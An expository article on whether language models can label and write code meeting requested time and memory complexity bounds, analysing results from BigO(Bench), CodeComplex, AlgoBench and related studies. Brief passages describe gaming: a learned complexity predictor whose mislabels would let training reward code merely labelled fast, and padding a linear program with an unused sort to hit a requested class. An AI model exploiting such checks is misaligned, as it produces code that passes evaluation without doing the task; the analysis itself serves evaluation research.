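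CodeComplex and BigO(Bench) follow different labelling conventions, so the right answer for a program can depend on which one is used. One CodeComplex program splits a line of text and loops over the pieces, which looks linear, but the annotators labelled it O(1) because the problem statement specifies that there are always three pieces. Baik and colleagues argue that nobody can determine such a program's complexity class from the code alone. BigO(Bench) instructs the model to ignore such limits, so the right answer there might be O(n). CodeComplex also assumes an idealised machine on which every memory access takes the same time, while BigO(Bench) bases complexity on what the Python interpreter actually does.

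*MEC3O* (Hahn, Lim and Han, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on CodeComplex. GPT-4o labelled 71.7% of the Java programs and 61.1% of the Python programs correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini got 65.1% and 62.3%, so here too the reasoning model had no clear advantage. Open models with seven or eight billion parameters mostly got between 48% and 56%, depending on the prompt. The classes in CodeComplex are fairly even in size, so giving the same answer every time would score poorly (about 17% on the Python programs if the answer were always O(n)). GPT-4o's 61.1% on Python is therefore stronger evidence of labelling skill than a similar score on BigO(Bench).

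Hahn and colleagues also found that small models are good at different complexity classes. They made the best model for each class its "expert", let the experts see and revise one another's answers, and took a vote weighted by expertise and confidence. This raised accuracy to 61.0% for Java and 57.6% for Python, still below GPT-4o. Better prompting of a single model brings smaller gains. *EnCur*'s prompts, which build up context about a program's structure, raised the average accuracy of three GPT models by 3.0% over standard prompting.

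*CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's open model CWM ranked second on BigO(Bench) for time prediction by All@1 but did worse on space. None of these scores comes from a model released in 2026, so the best current models can probably do at least as well.

Predicted labels have meanwhile found a use in training. *CoRe-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one model plans a solution and another codes it. A predictor then gives each complexity class a probability, based on the problem, the plan and the code. If the most likely class has probability ρ and a cost score s between 0 and 1, the planner's reward for time complexity is

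r = ρ · (1 − s).

The formula contains no running time, so a wrong label changes the reward directly. Suppose O(n) carries a penalty of 0.2 and O(n²) a penalty of 0.6. If the predictor labels a quadratic program linear with 90% confidence, the program receives a reward of 0.72 instead of the 0.36 it would have received with the right label. Training would then favour code that the predictor labels as fast, whether or not it is. *SwiftSolve* is less vulnerable to this because it relies mainly on timings.

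### How far the premise holds

When asked to label given code, the larger models of 2024 and 2025 gave the right time complexity for roughly 55 to 70% of programs. Part of the shortfall on BigO(Bench) is due to its labels. On memory complexity, most models scored no better on that benchmark than a constant answer would.

Repeating a requirement is easier because the words are already in the prompt, but a model can still misinterpret them. In a second transcript from Chambon and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B has to write a program for the segments problem with a complexity of O(n log n). Early in its reasoning, it rules out O(n²) and notes that it needs an O(n log n) solution, but then plans a linear-time method. The model has treated O(n log n) as an upper bound, which most clients would want, but the benchmark requires a tight bound.

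The plan itself is a sound way to meet an upper bound. It scans the list from each end, storing the largest left endpoint and the smallest right endpoint seen so far, and uses them to find the overlap that remains when each segment is left out. But a single transcript can't show how often models name a suitable algorithm. BigO(Bench) doesn't score the plan separately, so a model that picks the right method but codes it badly fails just as one that doesn't find it does. Models ought to do well on standard tasks such as sorting, because textbooks give the algorithm and its bound together. A proper test would have to score the plan before the model writes any code.

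There is also little evidence on whether models correctly state the complexity of their own code. *Analyzing Prominent LLMs* (2025) examines the complexity figures that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek gave for problems from LeetCode, a site for interview practice. It uses a statistical model to separate the effects of difficulty and programming language from the quirks of individual problems. However, counting the complexity classes that a model reports cannot show whether its programs are fast or its descriptions are too optimistic. That would require measuring each program and comparing the result with the model's description. Models' scores for labelling other people's code give little reason for confidence, and they may even overstate how well models label their own, because a model that was just asked for O(n) code can answer "O(n)" whatever it wrote.

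## What models write when the bound is stated in the prompt

BigO(Bench)'s code-writing task, complexity generation, scores only the program, so a model's misdescription of its own code doesn't affect the score.

### The request and the two checks

The prompt contains a full contest problem with its examples, followed by one sentence stating the bound, such as O(n log n). The rest of the prompt gives the same conventions as the prediction prompt and an instruction to reply with code only.

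Because the requested classes come from human solutions, a request is feasible as long as the framework measured those solutions correctly. Chambon and colleagues dropped classes that were rare for a problem or had an implausible number of variables. Still, if the framework had labelled a group of n log n programs as linear, the test set could ask for a linear solution that nobody has ever written. (A model could still succeed by writing an n log n program that gets the same wrong label.)

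The time test has 640 requests, one for each class of each problem, and each model answers every request 20 times. According to Meta's *BigO(Bench) Leaderboard*, the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text, was 0.6 for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.8 for the others.

A program must match the requested complexity class and pass every correctness test for the problem, but some of the tests in Code Contests are faulty. Chambon and colleagues cite a study that re-ran 1.72 million submissions and found that the tests for more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems rejected almost every correct solution. BigO(Bench) includes only problems with at least 50 passing human solutions, which should exclude the problems with the worst tests.

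### Three scores from one problem

Suppose people have solved a problem in both O(n) and O(n²) time, and a model is asked 20 times for each kind of solution. It succeeds 12 times for O(n) and 4 times for O(n²).

Pass@1 is (12/20 + 4/20) / 2 = 40%, and Best@1, which covers the O(n) request alone, is 12/20 = 60%.

For All@1, the evaluators pair the first answer to one request with the first answer to the other, the second with the second, and so on. A pair counts only if both programs succeed. If two of the 20 pairs count, All@1 is 10%.

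With k = 10, all three scores rise steeply. Only eight answers to the O(n) request failed, so any ten of them include a success, and Best@10 is 100%. For the O(n²) request, the chance that ten answers include at least one of the four successes is

1 − C(16, 10) / C(20, 10) ≈ 95.7%,

which makes Pass@10 about 97.8%. All@10, calculated from the two successful pairs, is about 76%. The same 40 programs therefore produce scores anywhere from 10% to 100%.

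A model that wrote the same correct linear-time program every time would score 50% on Pass@1, 100% on Best@1 and zero on All@1.

### Scores for time complexity

These are the results, in percent, for four of the 14 models and a baseline. The baseline is Llama 3.1 70B given the same prompts without the complexity requirement.

| | Program synthesis Pass@1 | Generation Pass@1 | Generation Best@1 | Generation All@1 |
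|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, bound not stated | 30.3 | 12.1 | 19.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1 | 29.2 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0 | 33.5 | 51.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 6.5 |

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show what 2026 models can do. It also omits the full DeepSeek-R1. The paper's introduction gives "DeepSeek R1" a score of 4.8%, but that figure belongs to the smaller distilled models. Chambon and colleagues stopped testing the full model because it used too much computation, and they say the partial run gave similar results on the complexity tasks.

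Nemotron-Ultra solves 80.0% of the problems when it may use any algorithm, but succeeds in only 33.5% of attempts when it must also match a requested time-complexity class. The second figure is 42% of the first. This ratio is between 40% and 42% for the other three models, and 40% for the baseline, which was not given a bound.

A model that ignored the bound would have a ratio of at most about 50%, since nearly every problem has two classes and a program can belong to only one. In practice the ratio would be lower, because some correct programs fall into neither class. The ratios in the table therefore look much like those of models that write the same program whatever the bound. They are only a rough guide, because stronger models solve harder problems, where the right class may be more difficult to reach.

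Prior exposure to the problems may also affect the scores. Code Contests has been public since 2022, and Chambon and colleagues assume that the models have already seen solutions in all the requested classes. This exposure is documented for *CWM*, Meta's model from September 2025. Its developers had another model write solutions to training problems from Code Contests, ran the programs, and trained CWM on 70,000 line-by-line records of their execution. BigO(Bench) disregards Code Contests' official split between training and test problems, so its test problems may well include some that were used to train CWM.

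Such training should help a model write correct solutions, but it's less clear that the model learns how running time grows with input size. CWM's developers discarded any record with more than 10,000 executed lines. A doubly nested loop executes that many lines at about n = 100, so the records for quadratic programs cover only small inputs.

### What changes when the prompt states the bound

Comparing GPT-4o with the baseline mixes two differences, the model and the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B allows a cleaner comparison, because Chambon and colleagues also ran it with the bound stated, as the starting point for their fine-tuning experiments:

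| Llama 3.1 70B | Time Pass@1 | Time Best@1 | Time All@1 | Space Pass@1 | Space Best@1 | Space All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound not stated | 12.1 | 19.0 | 0.9 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| Bound stated | 14.2 | 20.3 | 3.1 | 11.7 | 17.2 | 1.8 |

Stating the time bound helped a little, mostly on the slower classes. The success rate on those, calculated from Pass@1 and Best@1 as for prediction, rose from about 5.2% to 8.1%. Best@1 rose by only 1.3 points, which could be noise. All@1 more than tripled, so the model sometimes wrote different programs for different requests, but the increase of 2.2 points is only about seven of the 311 problems.

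For memory, stating the bound had no clear effect. Two of the three scores fell slightly and the third rose slightly.

The published baseline covers only Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that is weak by the table's standards. The reasoning models may respond more strongly to a stated bound, but testing that would require running each of them with and without the requirement.

### Efficient and inefficient classes

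All 12 models in a more detailed analysis do better when the prompt asks for the most efficient time-complexity class for the problem than when it asks for a slower one. Nemotron-Ultra succeeds in 51.8% of attempts at the most efficient class and 15.6% of attempts at slower ones. The figures are 46.5% and 12.1% for DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, and 43.5% and 15.1% for Qwen3 32B. Gemma 3 27B has the smallest gap, with 17.6% and 12.2%.

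Chambon and colleagues point out that people usually find slower algorithms easier to write. A contestant who can't find the n log n method can often still write the quadratic one, which may just try every pair. When the models fail on slower classes, it is mostly because they write programs that are faster than requested, so these failures don't suggest that the models find slow algorithms hard to code.

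The low All@1 scores result largely from this weakness. If success on the two classes were unrelated, Qwen3 32B would get both right in 0.435 × 0.151 ≈ 6.6% of pairs, and its measured All@1 is 6.5%. For Nemotron-Ultra, the same calculation gives 8.1%, but the measured score is only 6.1%. Differences in difficulty between problems should raise the score above the calculated value, since an easy problem is easy in both classes. Nemotron-Ultra probably falls short because it often writes much the same program for both requests, so success on one means failure on the other.

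People who state a bound in everyday work usually want an upper bound, and Best@1 is the closest of the three scores to measuring that. When the requested class is the best that people have achieved, a program is unlikely to fail by being too fast, so matching the class exactly is nearly the same as staying within it. On this reading, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B writes a correct program with the best known growth rate in a little under half of its single attempts, and GPT-4o does so in just under a third.

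Best@1 probably understates how often these models would satisfy a client, partly because measurement errors, such as confusing O(n) with O(n log n), can cause a program that meets the bound to be marked as failing.

Second, clients often set a looser time bound than the best achievable and would accept a program that beats it, but the benchmark counts such a program as a failure. None of the three scores measures how often a model meets a looser upper bound like this.

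### A correct program that failed

For example, in one transcript DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B plans a linear method when asked for an O(n log n) one. The task is to remove one segment so that the rest overlap as much as possible. The problem's first example has segments from 1 to 3, 2 to 6, 0 to 4, and 3 to 3. Removing the last one leaves an overlap from 2, the largest remaining left endpoint, to 3, the smallest remaining right endpoint. Removing any other segment leaves an overlap of length zero.

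The model's program scans from both ends, as planned. It makes four O(n) passes over the data to store the endpoints it needs, then finds the overlap for each possible removal in constant time.

In its reasoning, the model works through several of the problem's examples by hand and gets the right answers. It then adds up the passes and arrives at O(n) time, which it describes as acceptable for n up to 300,000. It doesn't return to the O(n log n) bound in the request. Its final reply includes an explanation, although the request was for code only, and again gives the complexity as O(n).

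The program passed the tests, and the framework measured it as O(n), so the attempt counts as a failure.

The model described its code correctly, and its description showed that the code did not match the request. Its mention of 300,000 segments suggests that it was working from the contest's limit on n, even though the prompt allows inputs that exceed such limits.

The program does meet O(n log n) as an upper bound. Chambon and colleagues say they ask for the tightest possible bound in their prompts, but in the one printed with this transcript they ask only for code that "has" the given complexity. Most programmers would take this to mean a tight bound when describing existing code, but probably an upper bound when requesting new code.

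An O(n log n) solution isn't hard to find. The human program that the same model labelled in the prediction task reaches that bound by sorting the endpoints. Whichever segment is removed, the largest remaining left endpoint must be one of the two largest overall, and the smallest remaining right endpoint one of the two smallest, so little work is left after the sort. The model could also have kept its linear program and added a sort whose result it never used. Chambon and colleagues remark that models don't come up with this trick. The trick might not always work, since Python's built-in sort is compiled and could take little time compared with the program's own loops.

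### Asking for big-Theta

If models miss slower classes partly because they read big-O as an upper limit, a request in big-Theta should help. Chambon and colleagues tried this with QwQ 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, along with a more detailed big-O prompt and one that sets out steps of analysis:

| Prompt | QwQ Pass@1 | QwQ Best@1 | QwQ All@1 | Llama All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original big-O | 26.9 | 37.8 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
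| Big-Theta | 28.8 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| Detailed big-O | 26.7 | 36.7 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| Steps of analysis | 27.0 | 36.3 | 9.7 | 2.2 |

With big-Theta, QwQ's All@1 rose from 8.3 to 11.7 while its Best@1 hardly moved. Its success rate on the slower classes, calculated as before, rose from about 16% to about 20%. These results are consistent with QwQ reading the new symbol as ruling out a faster program. The symbol made almost no difference when QwQ had to label existing code, where the context makes it easier to tell an upper bound from a tight one.

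This explanation can account for only some of the failures, however. Even with big-Theta, about four in five of QwQ's attempts at slower classes failed, and Llama 3.3 70B didn't improve at all. Chambon and colleagues explain QwQ's gain differently. In failed attempts, they found that models often drift from the original objective during long reasoning, and they think the extra detail in the new prompts steers them back to the complexity requirement. But the detailed big-O prompt added only half a point to All@1, which is hard to explain if the detail caused the gain.

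QwQ's scores also show that Chambon and colleagues measured All@1 values above 6.5. QwQ is missing from their main table, but it scored 8.3 with the original prompt (their text gives 9.6 for what appears to be the same test). The test conditions don't seem to have been easier than those for the main table, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.1 in these trials and 3.3 in the table.

### Several attempts

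A user who can test programs for both correctness and growth in running time can ask for several and keep one that passes both tests. With ten attempts instead of one, GPT-4o's score on the most efficient class rises from 30.2 to 59.5, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B's from 46.5 to 68.4, and Nemotron-Ultra's from 51.8 to 71.5. At ten attempts, the two reasoning models can match the best known class on roughly seven problems in ten.

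Gemma 3 27B gains much less, from 17.6 to 23.4. The share of problems it solves at all also rises little, from 37.7% with one attempt to 45.6% with ten, so its answers to a given problem probably resemble one another.

The scores for getting every class right grow proportionally faster because they start low. Qwen3 32B has the best All@10 for time, at 26.1, which is four times its All@1. It still fails to produce a matching pair of programs within ten tries on about three in four problems.

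These figures apply only if the user can recognise a program that meets the time bound. Without a timing test, a user who samples ten correct programs cannot reliably tell which ones meet it, so Best@1 is a better guide to what that user will get.

### Stated bounds on memory

The results for memory are close to those for time. Nemotron-Ultra has the best All@1, 5.6, with a Pass@1 of 30.4 and a Best@1 of 45.3. Qwen3 32B follows with an All@1 of 5.1. At the other end, Llama 4 Maverick gets both classes right in 0.8% of pairs, less than the 1.3% for the baseline that was given no bound.

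Models meet memory bounds almost as often as time bounds, even though most of them label memory use no better than if they always gave the same answer. A program can fall in the requested class by chance, since the memory test has only five classes and O(n) and O(1) are the most common. Nemotron-Ultra's Pass@1 for memory is 39% of its program synthesis score on the same problems, and the baseline's is 41%, so its success doesn't necessarily reflect any control over memory.

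## Whether describing and implementing really come apart

DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B labels both programs of a contest problem correctly 41.4% of the time, but it writes both successfully only 4.8% of the time. Numbers like these make it tempting to conclude that language models understand time-complexity bounds and then don't apply them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Models can describe a time-complexity bound correctly.
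2. When a prompt asks for a program that meets a bound, models often fail to write one.
3. They don't fail only because they can't write working code.
4. So what a model can say about a bound does not control what it writes.

The labelling scores only partly support the opening claim, since even the best models on BigO(Bench) mislabel more than a third of programs. Failures in the second step are easy to find, although many are programs that ran faster than requested. The rest of the argument is harder to check because the two scores come from separate prompts, one asking a model to label a program that a person wrote and the other asking it to write its own.

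### Broken code or the wrong growth rate

Chambon and colleagues separated coding failures from complexity failures for 12 models. The table gives seven of them, as percentages of all attempts at a requested time complexity (Codestral is a code model from the French company Mistral):

| | Works, right class | Works, wrong class | Fails tests, right class | Fails tests, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
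| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 33.2 | 46.8 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 28.8 | 41.2 | 3.9 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9 | 41.0 | 6.7 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.7 | 39.1 | 12.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 25.4 | 20.4 | 36.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.8 | 22.1 | 15.6 | 47.5 |
| Codestral 22B | 10.4 | 12.9 | 29.5 | 47.3 |

Nemotron-Ultra fails in 66.8% of attempts, and 70% of those failures are working programs in the wrong complexity class. For Codestral the share is only 14%, because most of its failures are programs that don't work. The share rises with coding ability, and it does so for memory too, from 17% to 68%. The third step of the argument therefore holds for the strong coders but mostly fails for the weak ones. The column for broken programs in the right class deserves little weight, because a program that crashes at the start is labelled O(1) whatever its intended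 complexity.

The two columns of working programs add up to 80.0 for Nemotron-Ultra, exactly its program synthesis score. For all 12 models, the sum is within a point of the model's synthesis score, so the two figures apparently describe the same attempts. If so, the ratio of about 0.42 between Nemotron-Ultra's generation and synthesis scores means that about 42% of its working programs are in the requested class.

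The same calculation gives a share of 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 45% for Codestral, so the best coder in the group is no better at hitting the requested class than much weaker ones. Chambon and colleagues warn against concluding that coding skill brings no control over complexity. Codestral produces working programs mainly for easy problems, where the requested class may also be easier to reach, while Nemotron-Ultra has to meet the requirement on hard problems too. The baseline, Llama 3.1 70B, is a more awkward comparison because its share is 40% even though it wasn't told the bound.

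### Comparing labels with working programs

The contrast between 41.4% and 4.8% exaggerates the gap. Both are All@1 scores, and requiring two successes reduces a low success rate proportionally more than a high one. A written program can also fail because of an ordinary bug, which has no counterpart in labelling.

A fairer comparison puts the share of correct labels beside the share of working programs that have the requested class. These percentages are arithmetic from the published scores, and the ones for slower classes assume two classes per problem:

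| | Most efficient class: labels right | Most efficient class: working programs on target | Slower classes: labels right | Slower classes: working programs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 75 | 67 | 53 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 75 | 65 | 52 | 19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71 | 62 | 52 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 58 | 44 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 47 | 52 | 34 |

When asked for the most efficient class, the top three reasoning models write programs in that class almost as often as they label such programs correctly. The difference is hard to interpret because always answering O(n) would get 68.5% of the labels in this column right. The gap is large for the slower classes, where DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B labels about half of the human-written programs correctly, but only a sixth of its own working programs are in the requested class.

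Misses on the most efficient class matter more in practice, because a working program that misses it is usually either too slow or mislabelled. Such programs make up about 28% of Nemotron-Ultra's attempts at that class. Label errors account for some of them, but a model that always hit the right class would still appear to hit it about 84% of the time, well above Nemotron-Ultra's 65%. The comparison is rough, since label errors can also turn a miss into a hit, but it suggests that roughly a fifth of Nemotron-Ultra's working programs really miss the best known growth rate.

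### Does the bound have any effect?

A model that always wrote the fastest known algorithm, and got it working for 80% of problems, would score 80 on Best@1, 40 on Pass@1 and zero on All@1. Nemotron-Ultra scores 51.8, 33.5 and 6.1, so it misses the fastest class and meets the slower one too often to fit this pattern.

A model that varies its approach, but ignores the bound, fits much better. If, whatever the request, 52 of its 100 attempts were working programs in the best class, 16 were working programs in the slower class, 12 were working programs in some other class and 20 didn't work, it would score 52 on Best@1, 34 on Pass@1 and about 8 on All@1. These are close to Nemotron-Ultra's real scores, so the scores alone cannot show that the bound has any effect on the programs Nemotron-Ultra writes.

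Showing that a bound influences the code requires running the same model with and without it, as Chambon and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 70B. Stating the bound raised the share of the model's working programs that were in the requested class from 40% to 48%. It also raised the share of problems for which the model wrote at least one working program in the slower class in ten attempts, from about 19% to about 28%. The model's score on the most efficient class barely changed, rising from 40.3 to 41.2.

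QwQ 32B probably also responds to the requested bound. When the prompt gives the bound in big-Theta notation, 49% of its working programs have the requested complexity class. That is close to the highest share a model could reach while ignoring the request, and such a model would be unlikely to reach it. For at least these two models, the evidence suggests that descriptions have weak control over code rather than none.

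### Why models miss the slower classes

The published failure rates confirm that slower algorithms aren't harder for models to code. Nemotron-Ultra's programs pass the tests in about 80% of attempts whether the prompt asks for the most efficient class or a slower one. For DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, the figure is about 70% in both cases. But when the prompt asks for a slower class, working code makes up a larger share of the failures for all 12 models, rising from 58.0% to 76.5% for Nemotron-Ultra.

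Among failed attempts at slower classes, the program was faster than requested in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and slower in 0.4% to 12%. In the rest, the growth rate was comparable but different, such as O(n log n + m) in place of O(n + m log m). A slower class is, by definition, one for which a faster solution exists, so a model that ignored the bound and wrote the usual solution would also produce a program that was too fast. Programs that crashed and were labeled O(1) may also add to the count of fast ones.

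The largest gap between labelling and writing therefore consists mainly of failures that would be harmless if the requirement were an upper bound. Models may also read the request as an upper bound, but that can't explain every miss, since QwQ still missed most slower classes when the prompt used big-Theta.

Labelling is also likely to be easier than writing, because a label is a choice from a short list of plausible answers, while a fast program may depend on an idea that takes a good contestant an hour to find. Many people can define O(n log n) and recognise it in code but fail to find an O(n log n) solution to a new problem, and this failure doesn't mean they misunderstand the notation. Requests for slower complexity classes avoid this difficulty, because adding redundant work can make a fast solution slow. They are therefore a good test of whether a model can apply the concept of growth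 rates when writing code, even though failing them does users little harm.

Chambon and colleagues also questioned the reasoning models directly about their failures. They report that the models could recognise all the complexity classes of a problem, yet wrote the optimal solution when asked for the less efficient ones. If this holds generally, it is hard to blame the failures on ignorance of what the slower classes look like. But they give no success rate for the probe, so we can't tell how often a model recognises a class but fails to write code for it.

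The models had probably seen human solutions in all the requested classes, which makes their results harder to interpret. This exposure should make writing easier, because a model could recall a quadratic solution instead of inventing one. Chambon and colleagues suggest that models fail to retrieve these solutions because training rewarded them for passing tests and never for matching a particular complexity. Exposure might also have helped with recognition, since a model that remembers a problem may remember what kinds of solutions people submitted. Testing the models on new problems would separate memory from understanding.

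With ten attempts instead of one, the success rate on slower classes rises from about 15% to 38% for Nemotron-Ultra and to 40% for Qwen3 32B, again assuming two classes per problem. These models can evidently write many slower programs that they usually don't write. If the chance of success were 15% on every problem, however, ten attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80% of them. The lower figures mean that the successes are concentrated on some problems, and that on about three in five the models don't produce a program in the slower class in ten tries. Part of the rise also comes from variety among the attempts, since a model with no bound in its prompt still reaches 19%.

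### The same problem, labelled and solved

If describing a bound helped a model meet it, the model should succeed more often on the pairs of problem and complexity class that it labels well. Chambon and colleagues tested this on ten models, using 640 pairs for time and 636 for memory. For each pair, they compared how often the model labelled the human solution correctly with how often it wrote a correct program in that class.

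All 20 correlations are positive but small, between 0.04 and 0.26. At 0.26, one score accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. For time, the correlation is 0.24 for Nemotron-Ultra and 0.09 for Codestral. Chambon and colleagues conclude that prediction and generation are nearly separate skills.

Weak correlations would also appear for less interesting reasons. A written program counts as a failure if it has any bug, so a model could identify every growth rate correctly and still show a weak correlation because it couldn't code the harder problems. Restricting the comparison to working programs would remove this effect. The model also labels programs that someone else wrote, and an odd Python idiom might make a program's complexity hard to see even when a cleaner program in the same class is easy to write. Errors in the framework's labels add further noise to the comparison.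 The correlations do rule out a tight link, in which success at labelling predicts success at writing.

Across whole models, however, labelling scores and writing scores for time have a correlation of 0.56, in a group that includes QwQ. Program synthesis scores correlate more strongly with writing scores, at 0.81, so the models that meet more bounds are mainly the ones that solve more problems. For memory, the two correlations are 0.1 and 0.76. A model that is better at most things will tend to score higher on both tasks, so a correlation across models does not show that one skill supports the other.

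### When the model writes a plan first

In practice, a plan that names an algorithm and explains why it is fast enough is a more useful description of a bound than a label. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, tested whether models can turn such plans into programs. They collected 83 problems from seven university and regional contests, each with the full official tests and an editorial, which is an explanation of the solution written by the person who set or tested the problem.

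They gave each problem to 19 models under three conditions. The model wrote C++ code directly, or wrote its own editorial and then coded from it, or coded from the expert's editorial. The prompts that included an editorial told the model to follow it exactly. A program had to pass all the tests within the contest's time and memory limits, so the requirement on growth was implied, not stated. These are the percentages of problems solved in a single attempt:

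| | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.2 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |

Plans do influence code, since the expert editorials raised the average success rate by 14.5 points. The models' own editorials made no difference on average, which suggests that many of them contained bad plans. But a correct plan was often not enough. Even with an expert editorial in the prompt, the average model failed on more than three in five problems, and GPT-5 failed on one in six. On the hardest third, the average success rate was 16.5%.

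Most of these failures have little to do with growth rates. Wrong answers were the most common verdict, and exceeding the time limit was less common. Expert editorials can also be terse and written for readers who know contest jargon, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own editorials. Models therefore fail to turn expert plans into working programs partly because they misunderstand the plans and partly because they fail to code them.

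Hadhoud and colleagues separated describing from implementing better by having a former medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics judge 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 11 problems. The medallist did not know which model wrote which, and judged 15 editorials correct and fast enough. Twelve of those led to accepted programs, two to programs that ran out of time and one to a program that crashed. None of the seven faulty editorials led to an accepted program.

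One of the two timeouts is a clear case of a good plan followed by slow code. DeepSeek-R1's plan, which matched the expert's, was to generate all the valid numbers in advance, store them in order and answer each query by binary search, which halves the remaining list at every step. But its program converted a number to a string every time it checked one, and it exceeded the time limit. The growth rate may still have been nearly right, since the time a string conversion takes depends only on the number of digits.

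Slow plans were just as common in this sample. Two of the seven faulty plans had the right idea but were too slow. In one, the task was to compare the borders of two shapes on a grid of R rows and C columns, for every way of placing one over the other. DeepSeek-R1's plan scanned all R × C cells for each placement. The expert's plan visited only the border cells, of which shapes of this kind have at most O(R + C). Code that followed DeepSeek-R1's plan faithfully would still be too slow.

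These counts come from one annotator and one contest, so they are only suggestive, but they fit a larger analysis. Hadhoud and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge all the model-written editorials, after checking that it agreed with the human on 18 of the 22. Programs usually passed when Gemini judged the plan correct, and were much more likely to exceed the time limit when it judged the plan correct in principle but too slow. On contest problems, a model's program tends to be about as good as its plan. This differs from the weak link between labelling and writing. The difference makes sense if the plan for a specific problem matters more than a general ability to name growth rates.

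More recent models have a similar weakness in choosing algorithms. In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) altered contest problems so that the original solution no longer works, for instance by raising the largest n from 2,000 to 200,000. Models mostly failed because they reused the old algorithm or chose one that was too slow, and much less often because of ordinary bugs. When GPT-4o-mini was told to name the required change of algorithm before writing code, 72.5% of its programs were correct and met the target time complexity, the best result of six prompting methods. Naming the algorithm first seems to have guided the code it then wrote.

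Song and colleagues also report that programs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 can pass the tests without meeting the required complexity, but their measure overstates how often this happens. It is the gap between pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five programs works, and the share of individual programs that are correct and fast enough. If 80% of a model's programs for each problem were correct and fast enough and the rest failed the tests, its pass@5 would be almost 100% and the gap nearly 20 points, even though none of its working programs was too slow. The reported gaps are 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, each measured on 52 problems.

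### Explaining without applying outside programming

Language models also fail to apply their own correct explanations outside code. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured these failures for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to write lines that follow it, and then recognises that its lines don't rhyme.

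A few good exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions such that anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way would get at least one wrong. Let f*(x) be the correct judgement of whether x is a valid use of the concept, and f(x) the model's judgement. The model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some other x.

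They used a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example of the concept and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged about 28% of given examples, on a yes-or-no question where guessing would give 50%. (The published rate for this last task is 0.55, because Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate so that 1 stands for guessing.)

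These rates show that a good definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. It is less certain that they reveal a kind of misunderstanding people don't have. The theory assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues defend this with examples of mistakes they think no such person would make, not with scores from human participants. For time complexity, the assumption is doubtful when the task is to find a fast algorithm, but more plausible when the task is to write a slow one.

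Another experiment bears more closely on whether a model can describe its own code. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. Reasoning models may therefore be much more consistent about their own output, but that doesn't make them accurate, since DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the tasks that asked it for a new example of a concept it had defined correctly.

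### A direct test

A direct test of the four-step argument would put one model through a whole sequence on the same problem. The model would:

- explain what the requested bound allows and rules out;
- name an algorithm that meets it;
- write the program;
- label that program in a new conversation, where it cannot see the request.

Timing the program would show whether the code met the bound and whether the label was right. Together, the results would show where the model failed. Suppose a model named the set-based method for removing repeated items, but wrote the quadratic function `unique` and later labelled it O(n²). It would have had all the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while writing the code. If it labelled the function O(n), it would also have failed to notice how Python searches a list. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B's linear-time program for the segments problem shows a third pattern,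 in which the model treated the bound as an upper limit from the start and its plan, code and label were then consistent.

Existing studies cover parts of this sequence. Chambon and colleagues use the same problem and class for both tasks, but the label is for a human's program. Hadhoud and colleagues link a model's plan to its code, but the only bound is the contest's time limit. *Analyzing Prominent LLMs* comes close to the final two steps. Its prompt has a model solve one of 150 LeetCode problems and then calculate the big-O complexity of the result. But the prompt doesn't specify a bound, and the model labels its code in the same reply. The running times come from LeetCode's judge, which reports how long a program took on fixed tests, not how that time grows with input size. In the sample prompt, the input strings have at most 20 characters, so even an exponential-time program might finish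 quickly.

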